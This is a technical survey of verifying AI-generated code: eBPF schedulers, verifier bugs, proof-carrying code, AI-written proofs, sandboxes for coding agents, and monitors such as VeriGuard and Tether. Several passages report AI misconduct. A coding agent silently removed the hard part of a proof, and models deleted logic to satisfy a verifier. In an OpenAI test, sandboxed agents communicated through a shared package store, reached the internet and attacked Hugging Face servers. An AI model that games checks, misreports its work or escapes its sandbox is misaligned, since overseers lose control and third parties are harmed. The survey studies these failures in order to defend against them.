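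As a further check, the kernel removes the eBPF scheduler and restores the default one if it detects an internal error or a task that is ready to run but stalls, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Extensible Scheduler Class* page. An administrator can do the same with a key combination. The stall check is deferred, so the backup program has already waited for some time when the kernel intervenes. A scheduler that lets the backup run occasionally, but far too rarely, may never trigger the check.

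### SchedCP

*Towards Agentic OS*, by Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), describes SchedCP, a system that lets AI agents choose, adjust or write Linux schedulers. The authors first asked the coding agent Claude Code to write a simple scheduler without special support. One of three attempts worked, taking 33 minutes and costing $6. Another produced only pseudocode, and the third produced a tool that records scheduling decisions. The agent also needed full administrator rights and could have crashed the machine during testing.

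With SchedCP, one agent studies the programs running on the machine and a second plans a strategy, using a library of existing schedulers. A third writes or adapts the code, and a fourth records how well it worked. The agents do not need administrator rights, because SchedCP itself decides what to install. A new scheduler has to pass three stages:

1. The kernel's verifier checks memory safety and termination.
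2. A static analysis specific to schedulers looks for logic errors that could cause starvation or unfairness.
3. A small virtual machine runs the scheduler to test its behaviour and speed.

SchedCP then issues a signed permit for a limited trial on the real system, and reverts to the previous scheduler if performance falls.

The largest gains came from existing schedulers that the agents selected and configured. The Linux kernel compiled 1.79 times as fast as with the default scheduler. On a scheduling benchmark, throughput was 1.60 times as high and the slowest responses were 2.11 times as fast, although the agents' first choice had performed worse than the default. For eight sets of batch jobs, the agents wrote a new scheduler that started the longest job first, which cut the average completion time by 20%. Writing it took 2.5 minutes and cost $0.45 per set, about a thirteenth of the time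 and money the unsupported agent needed. The paper doesn't report how many faulty schedulers each of the three stages caught, so it is weak evidence that the checks themselves work.

### MorphSched

*MorphSched* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-5.5 write a complete scheduler for each combination of machine, main program and background program. MorphSched first measures both programs under the default scheduler and sets a target for improvement. The model then writes a plan in a structured notation, for example "when the database becomes ready to run, give it high priority". MorphSched fixes the interface between the scheduler's part inside the kernel and its part outside, and two model sessions write these in parallel. An automatic check confirms that both match the interface before the compiler and the verifier examine the code. If the scheduler loads, MorphSched runs it and measures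 the result.

A model that tries only to speed up the main program may do so by starving everything else. MorphSched therefore calculates two shortfalls. Let L be the time within which the main program answers 99% of its requests, and L* the target for that time. Let B be the amount of background work done under the new scheduler, B₀ the amount under the default, and ρ the share that must remain. The shortfalls are:

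- Main program: max(0, (L − L*) / L*)
- Background work: max(0, (ρB₀ − B) / B₀)

MorphSched accepts a scheduler only if both shortfalls are zero. If ρ is 0.85 and a scheduler reduces background work to 60% of its former level, the second shortfall is 0.25, so MorphSched rejects the scheduler no matter how much faster the main program runs. In one test with the Redis database, the accepted scheduler reduced L from 14.1 to 10.9 milliseconds while the background program kept 89.2% of its speed.

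When code fails to compile or load, the model tries to repair it. The MorphSched paper reports that models tend to add redundant conditions, or to remove important logic just to satisfy the verifier. If the repairs keep failing, MorphSched returns to an earlier version and gives the model a summary of what went wrong. If the code loads but is too slow, the model changes the plan instead.

The accepted schedulers improved the main program's performance in all 120 combinations, by 26.5% on average and 87.3% at most. They also beat all five hand-written eBPF schedulers in four of six direct comparisons. But average response time, which was not the target, worsened in 9 of 90 cases, by up to 8.7%.

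The paper also lists the results of 69 attempts at writing a scheduler. Twelve failed to compile or pass the verifier. Of the 57 that ran, 33 missed the performance target and MorphSched accepted 24. The share of failures may be higher in practice, because the authors selected a successful run for each case whenever they had one.

Zhang and colleagues say that their checks do not prove a scheduler correct. The background requirement covers only the background program in the test, so a different program that starts later may still get too little time.

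### Faulty programs that the verifier accepts

*HEIMDALL*, by Dasu, Santra and colleagues (2026), describes nine classes of programming error that the verifier accepts. The authors found nine such bugs in widely used eBPF programs, and the developers have fixed eight of them. Five of the affected programs show how varied the errors are:

| Program | Fault | Result |
|---|---|---|
| bashreadline | Fills part of an 84-byte record but sends all of it | Leaks old kernel data |
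| filetop | Copies 4,096 bytes to obtain a short file name | Leaks about 4 KB of nearby kernel memory |
| biostacks | Gives the size of a pointer instead of the size of a name | Cuts command names short |
| BMC | Returns a code that means "pass" in one place and "drop" in another | Drops packets it should pass |
| Katran | Uses `=` (assign) instead of `==` (compare) | Overwrites a stored value |

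The leaks in bashreadline and filetop revealed where the kernel was in memory. Linux randomizes this location each time it starts to make attacks harder, and the leaked addresses defeat that protection. The verifier normally rejects a program that reads stack memory (its temporary storage) before writing to it, but by design, it allows this in certain privileged monitoring programs such as bashreadline. Most of the other faults are not visible in the bytecode. For example, compilation turns "pass" and "drop" into numbers, so the verifier cannot tell that a program returned the wrong one.

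Heimdall uses a language model to translate eBPF programs from C into Rust, where the compiler can catch many of these errors. It then tries to prove that the two versions behave identically, apart from certain faults in the original. It succeeded for 109 of 115 programs. The proof is necessary because the models made similar mistakes in Rust. Dasu and colleagues examined 152 translations and found that 21 ignored the result of an operation that can fail. Some translations that passed the verifier reproduced the original leaks.

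The verifier and the rest of the eBPF system contain bugs. *eBPF Security in the Wild* (Chen, Ming and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,766 vulnerabilities from 2016 to 2025. About 67% were in the runtime, the kernel code that eBPF programs use while they run. Another 19% were in the verifier, and 8% were in the compiler that produces the machine code. Most of the records are fixes to the kernel's source code, not known attacks, so they do not show how often an accepted program does harm.

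In a closer study of 642 of these vulnerabilities, 30 involved errors in how the verifier tracks numbers and 29 involved errors in how it tracks pointers. In one case from 2022, developers had introduced a new type of pointer without adding it to a list of restrictions. The verifier's record of a register could then differ from the register's real content, which allowed an attacker to read and change kernel memory. Vishwanathan and colleagues report that formal proofs now cover the verifier's arithmetic and branch operations up to a test version of Linux 7.1, but these proofs cannot cover errors that arise after verification. In another case that Chen, Ming and colleagues describe, the verifier had approved the bytecode, but the compiler then added an instruction that overwrote a correct result.

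Partly for these reasons, eBPF developers no longer rely on the verifier to stop malicious programs. Jia and colleagues explain that the verifier is meant to catch mistakes that would crash or hang the kernel, and that a trusted administrator is supposed to load the programs. A coding agent that an attacker has manipulated can't be trusted in this way, so if it can load eBPF programs, something other than the verifier has to decide which ones it may load.

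## Can generated code bring a proof that is checked before it runs?

Generated code can come with a proof, which the host system can often check much faster than anyone could find it. Necula and Lee proposed this for operating systems in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (1996). The kernel publishes a safety policy, and anyone who wants it to run a program must attach a formal proof that the program obeys the policy. This works even when the program's author is untrusted, because the kernel checks the proof itself.

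*Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) divides the work into three stages. First, the producer compiles the program and finds a proof, which may take a long time and need expensive tools or human help. Next, the host checks the proof with a short, simple program. The host can then run the code as often as it likes without further safety checks, since the proof covers every run. In one test, packet filters hand-written in machine code ran ten times as fast as equivalent filters in BPF (the forerunner of eBPF), which checked memory accesses during each run.

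The method also works if the producer is malicious, if the producer is an AI model that makes mistakes, or if an attacker alters the code on its way to the host. In each case, either the program doesn't match its proof and the host rejects it, or the proof is valid and the program is safe under the policy.

### A proof for a two-line program

Suppose a table with eight entries, numbered 0 to 7, holds four pairs of a key and a value. Pair `i` occupies entries 2i and 2i + 1. A generated program receives the number of a pair and calculates where its value is:

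```
1  r := i + i
2  r := r + 1
```

The host's policy contains a precondition, which the host guarantees before the program starts, and a postcondition, which the program must satisfy when it ends. Here the precondition is 0 ≤ i ≤ 3. The postcondition is 0 ≤ r ≤ 7, so the host can safely use `r` to read the table.

The host works backwards from the postcondition. At each line, it replaces `r` with the expression that the line assigns to it.

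| Point in the program | What must be true there |
|---|---|
| After line 2 | 0 ≤ r ≤ 7 |
| Before line 2 | 0 ≤ r + 1 ≤ 7 |
| Before line 1 | 0 ≤ i + i + 1 ≤ 7 |

The program is safe if the precondition always implies the last row. This statement is the verification condition:

For every whole number i, if 0 ≤ i ≤ 3, then 0 ≤ i + i + 1 ≤ 7.

If i is at most 3, then i + i is at most 6, and adding 1 gives at most 7. If i is at least 0, the result is at least 1. The producer writes this proof in a formal notation, and the host checks that each step follows from the rules of logic and arithmetic.

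The host derives the verification condition from the code it is about to run, so the producer cannot substitute an easier condition. If someone changes line 2 to add 2, the host gets 0 ≤ i + i + 2 ≤ 7. That is false when i is 3, so no valid proof exists.

Loops make the producer's job much harder. A proof about a loop needs an invariant, a condition that holds before the first pass and that every pass preserves. For a loop that finds the largest number in a list, the invariant is that the variable `m` holds the largest number seen so far. Necula calls the search for such conditions the main difficulty in producing proofs. The producer can sometimes avoid this search by adding a run-time check, such as a comparison before each table access, which makes the proof easy.

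### Thirteen bugs in a proof checker

Proofs can help when the Linux kernel's verifier rejects a safe eBPF program. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives the example of a program that stores two records one after the other in an 800-byte buffer. The first record occupies u bytes, where u is between 0 and 800, and the second occupies at most the remaining 800 − u, so together they never exceed u + (800 − u) = 800 bytes. But the verifier tracks the two lengths separately, each as a range from 0 to 800. It adds the ranges, gets a maximum of 1,600 bytes, and rejects the program.

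A research system called the eBPF Certificate Framework (BCF) gives such programs a second chance. The verifier writes down what would have to be true for the program to fail:

P ∧ ¬C

P describes the path through the program, here 0 ≤ u ≤ 800, and C is the safety condition, here u + (800 − u) ≤ 800. A solver outside the kernel searches for a proof that C is true whenever P is true. If it finds one, a checker inside the kernel examines it. The proof in this example has 33 steps and takes up 852 bytes. BCF and a related system have allowed the kernel to accept thousands of safe programs it used to reject.

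BCF's checker was about 5,000 lines of C that nobody had proved correct. When Cai and colleagues formalised it, they found 13 bugs. Six were unsound proof rules, four were missing checks and two were memory errors. The remaining bug made the checker accept any equation in certain steps. These steps made up 7.2% of all proof steps in a test on 361 program files.

One of the unsound multiplication rules allowed a proof to conclude y < x from 2y < 2x. This holds in ordinary arithmetic, but a signed 8-bit number can only range from −128 to 127, so 64 × 2 wraps around to −128. With y = 64 and x = 0, the rule leads from the true statement −128 < 0 to the false statement 64 < 0. Any conclusion follows from a false statement, so Cai and colleagues could build a 13-step proof that the checker accepted for every program. In their tests, a kernel with BCF's checker accepted forged proofs.

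They used Lean, a proof assistant (software for writing and checking formal proofs), to prove that their replacement, Keel, accepts a certificate only if the failure condition is impossible, that its C code makes no memory errors, and that its running time grows at most in proportion to the size of the input. Keel rejected the forged proofs and reached the same verdict as BCF's checker on all 1,588 real program files. For 98.6% of certificates, the check takes 12 to 13 microseconds.

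The largest part of Keel's own proof is 52,398 lines long. The AI tools Claude Code and Gemini 4 Argon helped write the proofs, but Lean checked every step, so their mistakes could not make a false proof pass.

Keel still depends on components outside its proof, including the eBPF verifier, which generates the failure condition, and the compiler that translates Keel's C code. With proof-carrying code, the host does not need to trust the code's producer, but it must still trust the checker or prove it correct, because a single bug in the checker can make every proof worthless.

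### How well AI models write proofs

In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) asked Claude Code to prove 4,257 lemmas (intermediate theorems) from Iris, a library for the proof assistant Coq. Iris is used to reason about programs whose parts run at the same time and share memory, which is some of the hardest material in software verification. They deleted the human-written proofs and cut off the agent's network access. Their system, Aria, had Coq check each attempt and returned the failing step to the agent, which could retry up to 30 times.

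Aria proved every lemma, 79.2% of them at the first attempt. It also proved all 217 lemmas about parts of Rust's standard library, and all 318 in a library where earlier AI provers had proved about one in eight. The original proofs were public, so the model may have seen them in training, but Kan and colleagues report that Aria's proofs differ from them except in trivial cases. Aria also proved 72 lemmas in Lean that had no existing Lean proof. In all these tests, the statements to prove already existed, and the agent wrote only the proofs.

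*Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (Paraskevopoulou, 2026) describes a larger, connected task in which Claude Code proved that one stage of a compiler preserves the meaning of programs. The agent wrote about 7,800 lines of proof in roughly 96 hours, using as a template a similar proof that had taken human experts several months. Paraskevopoulou guided the agent and reviewed its work. The proof covers only programs that finish running.

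Training against a verifier can also improve smaller models. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models partial credit for each part of a proof they completed. On a version of DafnyBench, a collection of programs in the verification language Dafny, the models received a specification and had to write both the code and the proof. Their success rate on unseen programs rose from 66.1% to 93.5%. On SWE-Proof, which uses models of real Python projects, it rose from 56.3% to 100%. The trained models also improved on programs for Verus, a verifier for Rust, although the training had included neither Verus nor Rust.

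DafnyBench's original task is easier, because the model receives working code and adds only the hints the verifier needs. According to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), the best single model's score on that task rose from about 68% to about 89%.

Success rates are much lower when a model has to produce everything from an informal problem. VeriContest tests this on programming-contest problems in Rust. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) cites end-to-end success rates of 5.5% for GPT-5.5 and 1.9% for Claude Opus 4.7 on part of the benchmark, and reports 7.8% for its own system. Newer models may do better. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that Lean has only a handful of benchmarks for verified code, and that success in formal mathematics doesn't necessarily carry over to verified code.

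Formal proofs can also be difficult for models to write in specialised subjects. *PROVE-RT* (Shahriyar, Ahmed and Al Arafat, 2026) tested whether models could turn published arguments about real-time scheduling into formal proofs, for example that a control task always meets its deadline. The models had few formal examples to learn from, and even with a purpose-built system they succeeded in only 44.7% of cases.

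### Proofs take longer than most scripts can wait

Finding a proof can take hours, even though checking one can take microseconds. Aria needed an average of 321 seconds of model time for each Iris lemma and 4.7 hours for the slowest. The whole Iris run took about 380 hours. Kan and colleagues used a flat-rate subscription, so they had no meaningful price per proof.

An agent that tidies a downloads folder cannot wait this long for each new script. Many users could tidy the folder by hand in five minutes, and a useful proof about the script would probably need several lemmas. Proofs are more practical for code that will run many times, such as a compiler or an eBPF program, and for simple rules that a solver can settle by itself, like the safety rules for the steel-mill controllers.

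Another option is to prove a small guard once and use it to check everything the agent does.

### VeriGuard

Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, use this approach. Suppose a company wants to stop an agent from sending email to outsiders. VeriGuard turns that request into a guard in five steps:

1. A language model writes a policy function, a short Python program that allows or denies an action. It also writes constraints, which are the function's preconditions and postconditions.
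2. A validator looks for ambiguities, such as whether a contractor counts as an outsider. The user answers its questions, or the system chooses the most plausible reading.
3. The model writes tests, runs them and revises the function until it passes or reaches a limit on attempts.
4. Nagini, a verifier for Python, tries to prove that the function satisfies its constraints. If the proof fails, the model uses the error message to revise the function or the constraints.
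5. When the agent later proposes an action, a language model extracts the details that the function needs, such as the recipients' addresses. The function then makes its decision before the action takes place.

The slow work happens before the agent starts, and each action needs only a call to a language model and a short calculation. Miculicich and colleagues tested VeriGuard on Agent Security Bench, in which attackers try to manipulate agents through prompts, tool results or stored memories. The results with Gemini 2.5 Flash were:

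| Defence | Successful attacks | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.9% | 42.1% |
| A language model judges each action directly | 0% | 40.2% |
| VeriGuard | 0% | 63.3% |

Without any attacks, the agent completed 61.7% of its tasks, so VeriGuard did not visibly reduce task completion here. With Claude Sonnet 4, VeriGuard again stopped all attacks but reduced task completion from 89.0% to 85.1%.

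VeriGuard's success depended largely on how it responded to a violation. With Gemini, blocking only the offending tool call stopped every attack, but the agent completed 44.6% of its tasks. Telling the agent which rule it had broken and asking for a new plan raised task completion to 62.1%, but 11.9% of attacks succeeded. The table shows the result of combining the two responses.

The benchmark provides little evidence that the proof improved security. A language model without any proof also stopped every attack. When VeriGuard's components were added one at a time, successful attacks fell to zero before formal verification was added. A proof could still matter in a rare case that the benchmark does not contain.

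The proof also does not cover the language model that extracts the details. In an example from VeriGuard's instructions, an email request names a recipient only as "Dona Jhonson". The expected output gives the address dona@example.com, which appears nowhere in the request. If the agent used a different address, the function could correctly approve dona@example.com while the email went to an outsider.

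### A valid proof of a useless specification

A proof establishes only what its specification requires. The following Dafny program, based on an example from Vempaty and colleagues, is supposed to return the largest number in a list:

```
predicate MaxCorrect(nums: seq<int>, m: int) { m >= 0 }

method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  ensures MaxCorrect(nums, m)
{
  m := 0;
}
```

The `ensures` line is the postcondition. Despite its name, `MaxCorrect` requires only that the result is not negative. The program always returns 0, so Dafny accepts it, even though the right answer for [5, 3, 7] is 7. A proper specification would require that the list is not empty, that `m` appears in it, and that no number in it is larger than `m`.

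Some generated programs have no specification of the correct result. Vempaty and colleagues reproduced an earlier system that generates Python code by way of Dafny. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the system's programs, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition. Dafny had checked that these programs were well formed and would finish, but not that they gave the right answers. The prompt's example had no postcondition either, so the model was following its instructions.

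Only 1.9% of the accepted programs had a postcondition that referred to a separately defined specification. A few of the others stated a condition directly, which can also be perfectly good. The paper's own system requires every program to refer to a separate specification, but 11.5% and 14.8% of its verified programs still failed hidden tests on two Rust benchmarks.

A specification can also be correct but leave out something the user needs. *AxDafny* (2026) describes an agent that verified solutions to 52 of 100 medium-difficulty contest problems. Only 6 of the 52 programs passed the contest's tests, because 44 were too slow and 2 used too much memory.

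### Ways to catch a bad specification

A direct remedy is to test the specification as well as the code. VeriContest turns the postcondition into a small program and runs it on right and wrong answers. For the list [5, 3, 7], a good specification accepts 7 and rejects 0. `MaxCorrect` accepts both, so it fails the test. This method can only find faults that the chosen answers reveal.

*Clover* (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) compares the code, the specification and a description in ordinary language. It has a model reconstruct one of the three from another and checks whether the result matches the original. For example, from the description "return the largest number", a model would write code that returns 7 for [5, 3, 7], so an original program that returns 0 would fail the check. Clover uses five such reconstructions and a proof that the code meets the specification.

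In a test on textbook-level programs, Clover accepted 87% of the correct examples and none of the deliberately incorrect ones. However, it assumes that the description allows only one result for each input, and "remove the duplicates" allows more than one. A model that misunderstands the request could also make the same mistake in every reconstruction.

Other checks stop a model from changing what it has to prove. While working on the compiler proof, Claude Code could not prove one statement, so it removed the difficult part without telling anyone. Paraskevopoulou discovered this only when a later theorem needed the missing part. Ma and colleagues use an audit that compares the submitted specification with the original and looks for steps that the model assumed instead of proving. During training, a program that passes the verifier with an altered specification scores lower than an honest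 partial proof. Aria rejects proofs that use Coq's command for skipping a proof, and checks that no lemma has disappeared or changed. These checks can't help if the specification the model received was already wrong.

Someone therefore has to read the specification. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that VeriGuard's guarantee depends on the user checking that the constraints express what the user intended. This is easiest when a short rule covers many programs, like the safety policy of a kernel, because experts can review it once. Specifications for individual programs can be much longer, and a user who does not read a 20-line script is unlikely to read a longer specification for it. Ma and colleagues report a median specification length of 16 lines in DafnyBench and 117 in SWE-Proof.

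The rule "delete a file only if an identical copy remains" would prevent the folder script's worst mistake. The earlier script could not satisfy this rule because it treated any two files of the same size as duplicates. But proving that a script follows the rule would require a formal description of how the file system behaves, and the proof would have to assume that no other program changes the files while the script runs.

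## What does a sandbox guarantee on the first run?

A sandbox limits what a program can reach regardless of what its code does, so it works without analyzing the program or proving anything about it. In an article on its coding agent Codex, OpenAI explains that the operating system starts each command with reduced permissions, and every program the command launches inherits them. The limits on the folder script therefore also apply to the `rm` commands it starts.

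Developers use sandboxes either to contain harm while code does its real job or to test the code somewhere harmless before the real run. Containment depends only on the sandbox's boundary, but the value of a test also depends on how closely it resembles the real run.

### What a sandbox restricts

| Resource | What unrestricted code could do | Typical limit |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Change or delete anything the user can | Writing only in chosen folders |
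| Processes | Inspect or stop other programs | Access only to its own processes |
| Network | Upload private files or download malware | No connections, or only to listed sites |
| Credentials | Use the user's passwords and keys | No real credentials inside the sandbox |
| Computing resources | Fill the disk or run forever | Caps on memory, disk space and time |

Anthropic, which develops the coding agent Claude Code, argues that a sandbox needs to limit both file and network access. Without network limits, an agent that an attacker has manipulated could upload the user's private keys. Even with network limits, the agent could escape the sandbox and regain network access if its file access were not also limited.

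Credentials are hard to withhold from a sandboxed command because legitimate commands often need them. Claude Code can give a command a placeholder instead of the real key, according to Anthropic's *Week 32 · August 3–7, 2026* (2026), a summary of new features. A proxy outside the sandbox relays the command's network traffic and inserts the real key when a request leaves, so the command can use the key without being able to read it.

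Limits can also make an agent less useful. The framework in *MuninAI* has three levels of network access: none, scholarly databases only, and full access. On the same questions about scientific papers, the level of access changed the system's accuracy by 17 to 21 percentage points.

### Five kinds of boundary

A program affects the outside world through system calls, which are requests to the kernel to open a file, start a process or send data. Sandboxes differ mainly in what handles these requests.

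| Boundary | How it works | What it relies on | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system rules | The computer's own kernel refuses forbidden requests | The kernel and the rules | Each operating system needs its own version |
| Container | The program gets a separate view of files, processes and network, but shares the computer's kernel | The kernel and the container's settings | Someone has to install the user's tools again inside it |
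| User-space kernel | An ordinary program, such as gVisor, handles most requests in place of the real kernel | The substitute kernel and the few real system calls it makes | Slower system calls, and some programs do not work |
| Small virtual machine | The program runs on a separate kernel with simulated hardware | The software that simulates the hardware | Extra memory and start-up time |
| WebAssembly | The program uses an instruction format that can reach only its own memory and the functions its host provides | The software that runs the format, and those functions | Many existing tools need conversion |

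Suppose the folder script may write only in the downloads folder, and a file named "holiday photo.jpg" makes it try to delete "photo.jpg" in the folder above. If operating-system rules enforce this limit, the kernel refuses the request. In a container or virtual machine that contains only the downloads folder, "photo.jpg" does not exist, so the deletion fails.

A bug in the computer's kernel can let a program escape from either operating-system rules or a container. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* therefore recommends, but does not require, a separate kernel, for example in a small virtual machine. The controls it calls mandatory block connections to arbitrary sites, writes outside the workspace (the folder the agent works in), and all changes to configuration files. Any of the five boundaries can enforce such rules, so a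 strong boundary with careless permissions can be worse than a weaker one with strict permissions.

OpenAI chose operating-system rules for Codex because, as its *Inside the Codex sandbox* explains, many developers' laptop setups are hard to reproduce in a container, and some of their work depends on tools installed on those laptops. Willison (2026), in *External sandboxes for coding agents*, instead moves every command into a separate Linux system that can reach only the folders and sites the user allows. The three prototypes use WebAssembly, Apple's containers and the QEMU virtual machine, and each works with the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Pi.

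### What Codex and Claude Code allow by default

| | Codex on the user's computer | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | On | Off until the user enables it |
| Writing | The workspace and temporary folders | The working folder |
| Reading | Most files the user can read | Most files, including stored credentials |
| Network | Off | Asks the first time a command needs a site |
| Command needs more access | Asks the user | May ask to run it outside the sandbox |

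The Claude Code column assumes the user has enabled the sandbox. If the sandbox can't start, for instance because a component is missing, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without a sandbox. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* describes a setting that makes this a fatal error instead. The sandbox covers only commands, so Claude Code's built-in file tools and any add-on servers run outside it unless the user runs all of Claude Code in a sandbox.

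Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several paid plans have started in "auto mode", in which an AI classifier reviews actions before they run. Users can enable the sandbox alongside the classifier. Without the sandbox, they rely on the classifier's judgement, with no limit enforced by the operating system.

Cornelißen (2026), in *Agenten-Sandbox*, reports that GitHub Copilot and Cursor, two other coding tools, now also have built-in sandboxes.

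A sandbox's default limits may not fit the task. The folder script refers to "downloads" by its relative name, so the agent must have started it from the folder above, which could be the user's home folder. If the home folder is also the workspace, the sandbox lets the script delete "photo.jpg" there. Codex reduces this risk by recommending read-only access for any folder without version control, software that keeps a history of changes. With read-only access, Codex has to ask before it edits files or runs commands, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

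A sandboxed program can also leave behind code that another program later runs outside the sandbox. Codex makes the `.git` folder read-only partly because it can contain hooks, which are scripts that the version-control program Git runs automatically. But OpenAI acknowledges that an agent could still put malicious code in a locally installed package, such as the code formatter Prettier. If the user's editor runs Prettier on every save, that code runs outside the sandbox. The agent only has to write inside its workspace to do this, and Git may not list the change because developers often tell it to ignore installed packages.

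Permitted websites are a similar weakness. Claude Code's standard proxy checks the name of the site but does not inspect encrypted traffic. A script that is allowed to download data from a file-sharing site can also upload private files to it.

### The shared service behind the Hugging Face attack

While testing the hacking abilities of several models in July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents in separate sandboxes, intending to keep them isolated from one another. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated on OpenAI's premises. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of the agents still communicated with one another, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

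The agents needed software packages, so OpenAI gave their sandboxes shared access to Artifactory, an internal package store. METR's understanding is that Artifactory was not explicitly designed to keep its users apart. It had internet access so that it could download packages. The agents used it to exchange messages and reach the internet, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that they eventually ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data.

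Each sandbox enforced only its own limits, and the isolation of the whole system was assumed. If two sandboxes can write to and read from the same service, such as a package store, a shared cache, a log server or a proxy that controls network access, that service is part of the boundary and needs the same scrutiny as the sandboxes. A direct test is to leave a harmless file from one sandbox and look for it from another. For local use, Codex includes a command that runs any chosen program under its sandbox, so a user can check what the sandbox blocks.

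Warning signs had appeared earlier. The first message dates from 12 May, and a team at OpenAI noticed messages and forbidden internet access later that month. The people who handled an Artifactory outage in early July did not know how significant this was. They rebuilt the service, which erased the messages, and the tests resumed. Agents had set up a new message board by 8 July.

The main model was an unreleased research system running with reduced safeguards. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. Because these conditions were unusual, the case is weak evidence of how often an ordinary coding agent would attack another company, but it is stronger evidence that persistent agents will find gaps that a sandbox's designers overlooked. OpenAI has since begun to build more isolated sandboxes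 and restrict internet access further.

### What 300 clean trial runs establish

A sandbox can also be a place to try code before its real run. Suppose a script fails in a share p of the situations it might meet. If n trial runs are independent, the probability that all of them are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large.

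| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If the true failure rate were 1%, 300 clean runs in a row would happen only 4.9% of the time. A higher rate is possible but would make such a streak even less likely. A single clean run, which is all many generated scripts get, rules out almost no failure rates.

A bound of 1% may also be too weak. If 10,000 people each run the script once, about 100 of them could still lose files.

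The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and that the trial inputs resemble the real ones. Running the folder script 300 times on the same folder counts as one trial, because the script does the same thing every time. Running it on 300 different folders is better, but if none of them contains a file name with a space, the trials won't reveal a fault in how the script handles spaces. Likewise, 300 flights without a failure in a windless simulator put no upper bound on how often the drone's network fails in a gust.

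The bound also applies only to the program that ran. If a trial fails and the agent repairs the script, the count starts again at zero. An agent that writes a new script for every task never runs any one script 300 times. Someone could instead run 300 different scripts once each to bound the failure rate of the agent's scripts on similar tasks, but they would learn little about any particular script.

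### Behaviour that a short trial misses

Some faults appear only at certain times. If a script calculates dates incorrectly only when it runs on 29 February, 300 trials in one December afternoon would not reveal the fault. Other programs fail only after hours of use, for example when a log file has filled the disk.

Other behaviour depends on the environment. A sandbox usually has no network connection, few files and no real credentials. Suppose a script downloads a list of files to delete, and stops with a message if the download fails. In the sandbox the download fails, so the script deletes nothing. In the real run the download works and the script starts deleting files. The person who controls the list can also change it between the two runs.

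Malicious code can exploit these differences by waiting for a date, counting how often it has run, or looking for signs of a sandbox, such as an unusual user name or an empty home folder. The statistical bound then fails completely, because the attacker has made the trials differ from the real run. Longer trials and more realistic sandboxes make this harder, but a program can always wait longer than the trial lasts.

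A trial is much more informative if it uses an exact copy of the real input. Running the folder script on a copy of the user's downloads folder tests how it handles that folder, rather than how often it fails on folders in general. If the script always does the same thing with the same files, and nothing changes before the real run, one trial shows exactly what it will do.

### A clean run and a correct result

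Even an exact trial is useful only if someone checks the right thing. The script that treats files of equal size as duplicates could receive any of MuninAI's three labels (linted, compiled or executed), even if it deletes a picture that has no copy.

"Executed" is the strongest of the three labels because it rules out faults that would have stopped that particular run. To find the deleted picture, someone has to check how the run changed the folder against a rule such as "delete a file only if an identical copy remains". A trial therefore needs a specification too, although it only has to check one result against it rather than every possible result.

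### Tether: checking effects before they become real

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) combines containment with observation. It runs each command an agent proposes in a temporary layer on top of the real file system. The command can read the real files, but its changes go into the layer. If the observed effects obey the rules, Tether applies the changes to the real files without rerunning the command, which could behave differently the second time. Otherwise it discards the changes.

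While the command runs, Tether records its system calls and translates them into 11 basic actions, such as reading, copying or uploading a file. A local proxy holds each network request until Tether has checked everything the command has done so far. The recorded calls also show the effects of a Python script whose behaviour would be hard to predict from its text.

Tether also remembers earlier steps. Every file has a label that shows how confidential it is, for example:

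Public < Internal < Sensitive < Secret

When a command copies a file, the copy takes over the original's label. In the paper's example, an agent may read a company's inventory, `servers.csv`, but must not send it to an outside website. The agent then runs three commands:

| Command | Label of `report.txt` afterwards | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Upload `report.txt` | Public | Allowed |
| Copy `servers.csv` over `report.txt` | Sensitive | Allowed |
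| Upload `report.txt` again | Sensitive | Denied |

The two uploads use exactly the same command. A check on the text of the command would have to allow both or deny both.

An agent could also read the inventory and type its contents into a request without copying the file. Tether therefore keeps a label T for the agent itself, which is the highest label of anything the agent has read. In the example policy, the agent may upload a file f to an outside website only if

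max(T, label of f) = Public.

If the agent displays the inventory on its screen, T rises to Sensitive, and Tether then denies all uploads to outside sites, even uploads of public files.

Tether was tested on recorded runs of coding agents from two benchmarks, some with a hidden harmful task and some without. It was compared with Claude Code's auto mode, using Claude Sonnet 5 as the classifier.

| Monitor | Harmful runs blocked | Harmless runs blocked |
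|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 of 344 (100%) | 74 of 1,590 (4.7%) |
| Auto mode, standard rules | 315 of 344 (91.6%) | 155 of 1,590 (9.7%) |
| Auto mode, with Tether's rules | 307 of 344 (89.2%) | 55 of 1,590 (3.5%) |

Auto mode did not detect attacks hidden inside scripts, and its verdict on the same run could change from one attempt to the next.

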